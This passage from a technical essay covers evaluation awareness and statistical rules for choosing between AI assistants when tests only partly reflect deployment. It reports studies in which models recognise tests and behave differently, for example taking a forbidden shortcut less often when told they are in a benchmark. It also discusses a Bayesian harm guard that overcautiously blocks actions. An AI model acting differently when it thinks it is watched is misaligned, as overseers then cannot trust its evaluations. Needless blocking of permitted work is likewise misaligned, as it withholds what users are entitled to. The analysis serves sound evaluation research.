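A model that recognises a test may not behave as it does in ordinary use. The testing itself then causes the shift, and more tests of the same kind repeat the error. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The probability that a model gave a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random transcript from real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. For each of the three companies with closed models in the study, the newest model scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that all six models it studied also distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in their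 internal activity.

These figures imply a large total variation distance. If two distributions are a distance t apart, no scoring method can exceed a probability of 1 − (1 − t)²/2. A result of 0.76 therefore requires a distance of at least 0.31, and 0.89 requires at least 0.53. Both are far above 0.025, the distance at which A's lead of 0.05 stops being safe. But the transcripts in the study also covered different kinds of tasks, which accounts for an unknown part of the distance.

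A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily act on that recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it varied independently. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

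When a model behaves differently in tests than in deployment, a test can make it look better or worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in roughly comparable real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' guesses about the test's purpose seemed to matter. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed correctly, and in 22.8% when they guessed that it measured the opposite, resistance to malicious instructions.

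If the test had lowered every model's result by the same amount, the ranking would still be right. But its effects differed so much between models that one could trail another by 27 points in the test and do equally well in real use.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal and, by its own account, very tentative experiment in which two of Anthropic's models were told that they were in a benchmark. This reduced how often Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% of runs to 7%, while the rate for Claude Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut less often in both conditions, but the gap between the models doubled from 23 to 46 percentage points when they were told.

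Developers can't correct for such effects without knowing their direction and size. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 gives little or no indication of how awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour. An AI judge with access to the model's internal activity concluded that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

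Importance weighting, which would give more weight to tests the model doesn't recognise, could in principle help. If a model recognises 80% of the tests and mistakes 20% of real tasks for tests, the weights are 0.25 for recognised tests and 4 for the rest, and 1,000 tests give about as precise an estimate as 308 equally weighted ones. But a model may recognise a test without any visible sign, and the tests it fails to recognise may differ from the others in difficulty. The company can avoid both problems by judging a random sample of outputs from real use, as long as the model can't tell which outputs the company will judge.

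## Which choice to make when the tests are only partly valid

If the company must choose an assistant before it can judge any outputs from real use, its tests may not show which one will do better in real use. Economists call this problem partial identification, because even unlimited data of the same kind would only narrow the unknown quantity to a range. In *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, Manski (2022) distinguishes it from sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

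Suppose A leads B by 0.05 in the tests, with no sampling error, and the company knows only that the lead in deployment will be within 0.10 of that. A shift of at most 0.05 in total variation distance would give this bound, by the reasoning behind the 2ε condition. A's lead in deployment could then be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.15.

A second source of evidence can sometimes settle the choice. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes intersection bounds, which keep only the values that every source allows. If tests in another department showed a lead of 0.12, and the deployed lead had to be within 0.10 of that too, the deployed lead would be between 0.02 and 0.22. Together the two sources would leave a range of 0.02 to 0.15, so A would be the better choice. This works only if both limits are right. From here on, the company has only the first source.

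### Expected value, maximin and minimax regret

A company that maximises expected value puts a prior on A's possible leads over B and picks the assistant with the higher average quality. If every lead from −0.05 to 0.15 is equally likely, the average is 0.05 and the company picks A. If −0.05 has a probability of 80% and 0.15 has 20%, the average is −0.01 and it picks B. This criterion lets the company give more weight to a likely shift than to a barely possible one but, unlike in the earlier shrinkage example, more tests don't reduce the effect of a wrong prior.

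Maximin needs no prior. It picks the option whose worst possible quality is highest, so the choice depends on more than the lead. Suppose B is in use and the company knows that its success rate will stay at 0.75. A's rate is then between 0.70 and 0.90, so maximin picks B. If A were in use instead, with a known rate of 0.80, B's rate would be between 0.65 and 0.85, and maximin would pick A. Maximin makes sense for a company that must not fall below a certain success rate, but it ignores possible gains. In the first example, it would keep B even if A's rate could be anything from 0.74 to 1.

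Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best one available in the same circumstances. Choosing A risks a regret of 0.05 and choosing B risks 0.15, so the company picks A, whichever assistant it already uses. Like maximin, the criterion gives a barely possible case as much influence as a likely one. The choice between two systems can also change when a third becomes available. Suppose that A either trails B by 0.05 or leads it by 0.15, and that the company can now also choose an assistant C. C beats B by 0.20 in the first case and trails A by 0.60 in the second. The largest regrets are now 0.25 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.60 for C, so the company switches from A to B without having learned anything new about either.

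### Randomising between A and B

The company can reduce its worst expected regret by choosing at random. Let p be the probability that it picks A. If A is better by 0.15, the expected regret is 0.15(1 − p), and if B is better by 0.05, it is 0.05p. Raising p lowers the first and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

0.15(1 − p) = 0.05p, so p = 0.75.

The expected regret is then at most 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375, and no other rule can guarantee a lower maximum. If A's lead is −0.05 with probability 0.75 and 0.15 with probability 0.25, choosing A loses 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375 on average and choosing B loses 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375, so choosing randomly between them loses the same. Since every rule loses 0.0375 on average across the two cases, it must have an expected regret of at least 0.0375 in one of them.

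In general, if A could be better by at most M_A and B by at most M_B, Manski gives the probability of choosing A and the resulting limit on expected regret as

p = M_A / (M_A + M_B) and M_A·M_B / (M_A + M_B).

A company that maximises expected value gains nothing from randomising between A and B, because the resulting expected quality is a weighted average of the expected qualities of A and B. If all leads in the range are equally likely, choosing A loses about 0.006 on average, while randomising with p = 0.75 loses about 0.019.

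Sending 75% of requests to A and 25% to B involves the same mathematics but gives a better result. A coin toss leaves the company with one assistant and a regret of up to 0.05 for A or 0.15 for B, and 0.0375 is only an average over tosses. With a split, the average loss per request is at most 0.0375, apart from chance variation between requests. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, shows that minimax regret leads to such splits in a large class of planning problems. When decisions come in sequence, the planner can also learn from each group and adjust the split for the next, which Manski calls adaptive diversification. The company could judge outputs from both assistants in real use and soon find out which is better.

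Splitting is not always possible. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms of equal treatment may require a planner to treat everyone alike. The best single choice is then A, with a regret of up to 0.05.

If the company can deploy only once and can't reverse the decision, it can't split the deployment between the assistants or learn from the results, and simply choosing A is more sensible than tossing a weighted coin. If the coin picked B, the company would know no more than before about which assistant is better and would face a possible regret of 0.15, so it would have good reason to ignore the toss. Randomising makes more sense against an opponent who knows the company's rule and can influence the conditions but can't predict the toss. Without such an opponent, choosing A raises the worst-case expected regret by only 0.0125 and avoids a 25% chance of ending up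 with B. A company that especially dislikes large losses has even less reason to choose B. If it minimises the worst-case expected squared regret, the equation becomes 0.0225(1 − p) = 0.0025p, and it picks A with probability 0.9.

### When the tests are noisy as well

In practice, the company doesn't know the tested lead exactly. *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (Manski, 2004) studies minimax-regret choice between treatments using samples from a randomised experiment. *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data* (Stoye, 2007) adds missing outcome data and finds that the best rule randomises between two simpler ones. *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments* (Stoye, 2012) considers experiments that are only partly valid for the people the planner will treat, which is the problem the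 company faces.

Let μ be the true tested lead, σ the standard error of its estimate, and k the largest possible difference between the tested and deployed leads, here 0.10. Suppose the company simply picks whichever assistant did better in the tests. With normally distributed errors, it picks A with probability Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the deployed lead is μ − k, and this is negative, the expected regret is

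(k − μ) × Φ(μ/σ).

At μ = 0 this is k/2, or 0.05. For a slightly larger μ, the company loses less when it wrongly picks A but makes that mistake more often. The second effect is stronger if

k > √(π/2) × σ ≈ 1.25σ,

and the worst expected regret then exceeds k/2. Below this threshold, picking the leader is the minimax-regret rule, but above it, randomising does better. If A and B succeed on 80% and 75% of separate test tasks, the company passes the threshold at about 55 tasks each. It may seem odd that better data should call for a coin toss. With few tasks, chance already decides which assistant comes out ahead, and with more tasks the company has to add the randomness itself.

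Randomising brings the worst expected regret down to k/2, and more tests can't reduce it further. If the true tested lead is zero, the deployed lead could be k in either direction, so whatever the probability of picking A, one of the two cases has an expected regret of at least k/2. (The limit of 0.0375 was lower because the company knew that the tested lead was 0.05.)

*Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2023) extended Stoye's result to several sources of data and more general limits on the shift. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2025) showed that the standard criteria do little to narrow the choice of decision rule in such problems, assuming normally distributed data with a known variance.

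Their first result concerns admissibility, a modest requirement. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in every possible case and better in some. When the tests can leave it unclear which assistant is better, every rule is admissible, even one that always picks the assistant that did worse in the tests. To dominate a given rule, another rule would have to pick A at least as often whenever A is better in deployment, and at most as often whenever B is. For a whole range of tested leads, either assistant could be better in deployment, so the two rules must pick A equally often at each of these leads. If the data are normally distributed, only identical rules can do this.

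The second result is that a maximin rule may not use the data at all. Suppose the company must choose its rule before testing, B's success rate is certain to be 0.75, and A's could be lower. Always keeping B guarantees 0.75. Because the tests are noisy, any rule that sometimes picks A will also sometimes pick it when it is worse, so that rule guarantees less than 0.75. Under maximin, the company therefore keeps B even if A wins every test. This theorem applies whenever the worst outcome of keeping B can occur in a case where A is no better.

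Minimax regret does use the data, but it may not give a unique answer. When the possible shift is large compared with the sampling error, Montiel Olea and colleagues find infinitely many minimax-regret rules. All of them randomise for some test results, at least among rules that base the choice on one particular weighted sum of the data and favour A more as that sum rises. (A rule could avoid an explicit coin toss by using, say, the last digit of a test score, but that is randomising in disguise.)

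Two of these rules show how much the advice can differ. Under the first, the probability of choosing A rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the observed lead goes from about −k to k. The second, which comes from Stoye and Yata, uses the probability

Φ(observed lead / √(2k²/π − σ²)).

Both rules pick A 75% of the time when each assistant is tested on 400 separate tasks and A's observed lead is 0.05. If the observed lead is 0.12, the first rule always picks A, while the second still picks B about 5% of the time. Montiel Olea and colleagues favour the first rule because it randomises over the narrowest range of results, which suits policy makers who are reluctant to randomise.

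A company that can split its requests may also want to avoid splits that occasionally turn out very badly. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2023) therefore minimises the worst-case average of squared regret. The best rule by this measure always gives both options a share of the requests, even if the tests are fully valid, and the split moves towards 50:50 as the possible shift grows.

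### Lower confidence bounds

If B is already in use, the company can keep it and switch only when confident that A is better. It subtracts a margin for sampling error and another for the shift from A's observed lead, and switches if the result is above zero. With 6,700 shared tasks, the two margins are 0.03 (at 95% confidence) and 0.10, so the observed lead must exceed 0.13. Inference-time pessimism and the Safe Improvement rule are similarly cautious, but neither accounts for a shift between tests and deployment.

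Unlike maximin, this rule uses the data, and it rarely replaces B with something worse. But it can miss large gains. Even with exact tests, it would reject A at a tested lead of 0.09, although A's deployed lead could be as high as 0.19. It suits a company for which switching to a worse system does much more harm than missing an improvement of the same size.

The company might instead compute a confidence interval for the tested lead, widen it by k on each side, and apply minimax regret to the resulting range. Manski warns that statistical decision theory does not justify ignoring the cases outside a confidence set. The company should judge the whole procedure by how it performs in every possible case, including those where the interval misses the true value.

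### Stopping when the training data give no guidance

An AI agent that works in steps can start a task and hand it over when it no longer knows what to do. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies an agent that learns by imitating an expert. The agent has demonstrations from a training environment, which include both the situations the expert went through and the expert's actions. From the test environment it has only the situations. How one situation leads to the next may differ arbitrarily between the two environments. If they have no situations in common, even unlimited demonstrations can't show what the expert would do in the test environment, so no guarantee is possible unless the agent is allowed to stop.

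Goel and colleagues require the agent to stop rarely in the training environment and to have low regret before it stops in the test environment. Their method, SeqRejectron, works as follows for experts that don't act at random:

1. Keep every policy under consideration that agrees with the expert's demonstrations.
2. Choose one of these as the agent's own policy and a few others as validators, using the situations from the test environment.
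3. Follow the agent's policy as long as all the validators would take the same action, and stop at the first disagreement.

A symmetry argument shows that a few validators are enough. If 19 validators and one challenger are drawn independently from the same distribution over policies, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the agent on any sequence of situations. The challenger is therefore strictly first at most 5% of the time. A theorem from game theory then gives a way of choosing validators that works, on average, against every challenger. The expert is one of the possible challengers, so the agent usually stops before it acts differently from the expert.

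The number of demonstrations needed is on the order of log|Π|/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and ε is the tolerated stopping rate and regret. This number does not grow with task length as long as the total loss over a run stays bounded. Checking every step separately would multiply the bound by the square of the number of steps.

The guarantee doesn't cover what happens after the agent stops, and the agent may stop on every task in the test environment. Stopping may be acceptable if an engineer can take over. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a database could do more damage than one that never started, and the theorem's regret would not include that damage.

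### Bayesian caution with and without i.i.d. data

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose to check each action before an agent takes it. The system considers many theories of how the world works, gives each a prior probability, and updates these as data arrive. It blocks an action if a sufficiently plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues prove one guarantee for i.i.d. data and another for data that may depend on the past and change over time:

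| | I.i.d. data | Data that need not be i.i.d. |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true theory, given the data | Approaches 1 | Never falls below δ times its prior, with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Theory used to judge an action | The one with the highest product of its own probability and the probability of harm it predicts | The one that predicts the most harm among a set of plausible theories |
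| When its harm estimate is at least the true probability of harm | From some point on, but the theorem doesn't say when | At all times, with probability at least 1 − δ |
| What the theories must satisfy | The true theory has a positive prior, and no two theories predict the same distribution of data | The true theory has a positive prior, and the developer knows a lower limit on it |

The second guarantee holds because the inverse of the true theory's probability does not grow on average. As with the imaginary bets in CITE, the probability that this inverse ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. The system forms the plausible set by ranking the theories by probability and keeping each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all the theories ranked above it. The guarantee requires α to be less than δ times the true theory's prior.

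The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose one theory has a probability of 99.9% and puts the risk of harm at 0.1%, while another has a probability of 0.1% and puts the risk at 50%. Averaging over the theories gives a risk of 0.15%. The i.i.d. method compares 0.999 × 0.001 with 0.001 × 0.5, selects the first theory, and gives 0.1%. If the true theory's prior is at least 2% and δ = 0.05, the other method can use α = 0.0005, which keeps the second theory in the set and gives 50%.

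Bengio and colleagues tested both methods in a simulated game. An agent chooses among ten options, and the episode ends in an explosion if a reward is too high. The agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so the data are not i.i.d. With a small α, the second method blocked almost every action, which prevented most explosions but left little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging over the theories. The i.i.d. method, whose assumptions did not hold in this game, was about as cautious as the second method with a small α.

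The two guarantees also differ on the choice between A and B. Suppose one theory predicts that A will beat B by 0.15 in deployment, another predicts that A will trail by 0.05, and both predict the same test results. However many tests the company runs, the ratio of the theories' probabilities stays at its prior value. The i.i.d. guarantee excludes such pairs, but the other guarantee allows them, and both theories stay in the plausible set if their priors are large enough. If the company counts doing worse than B as harm, the method then blocks A, as maximin did when B's success rate was known. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of overcaution among the open problems, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help limit it.
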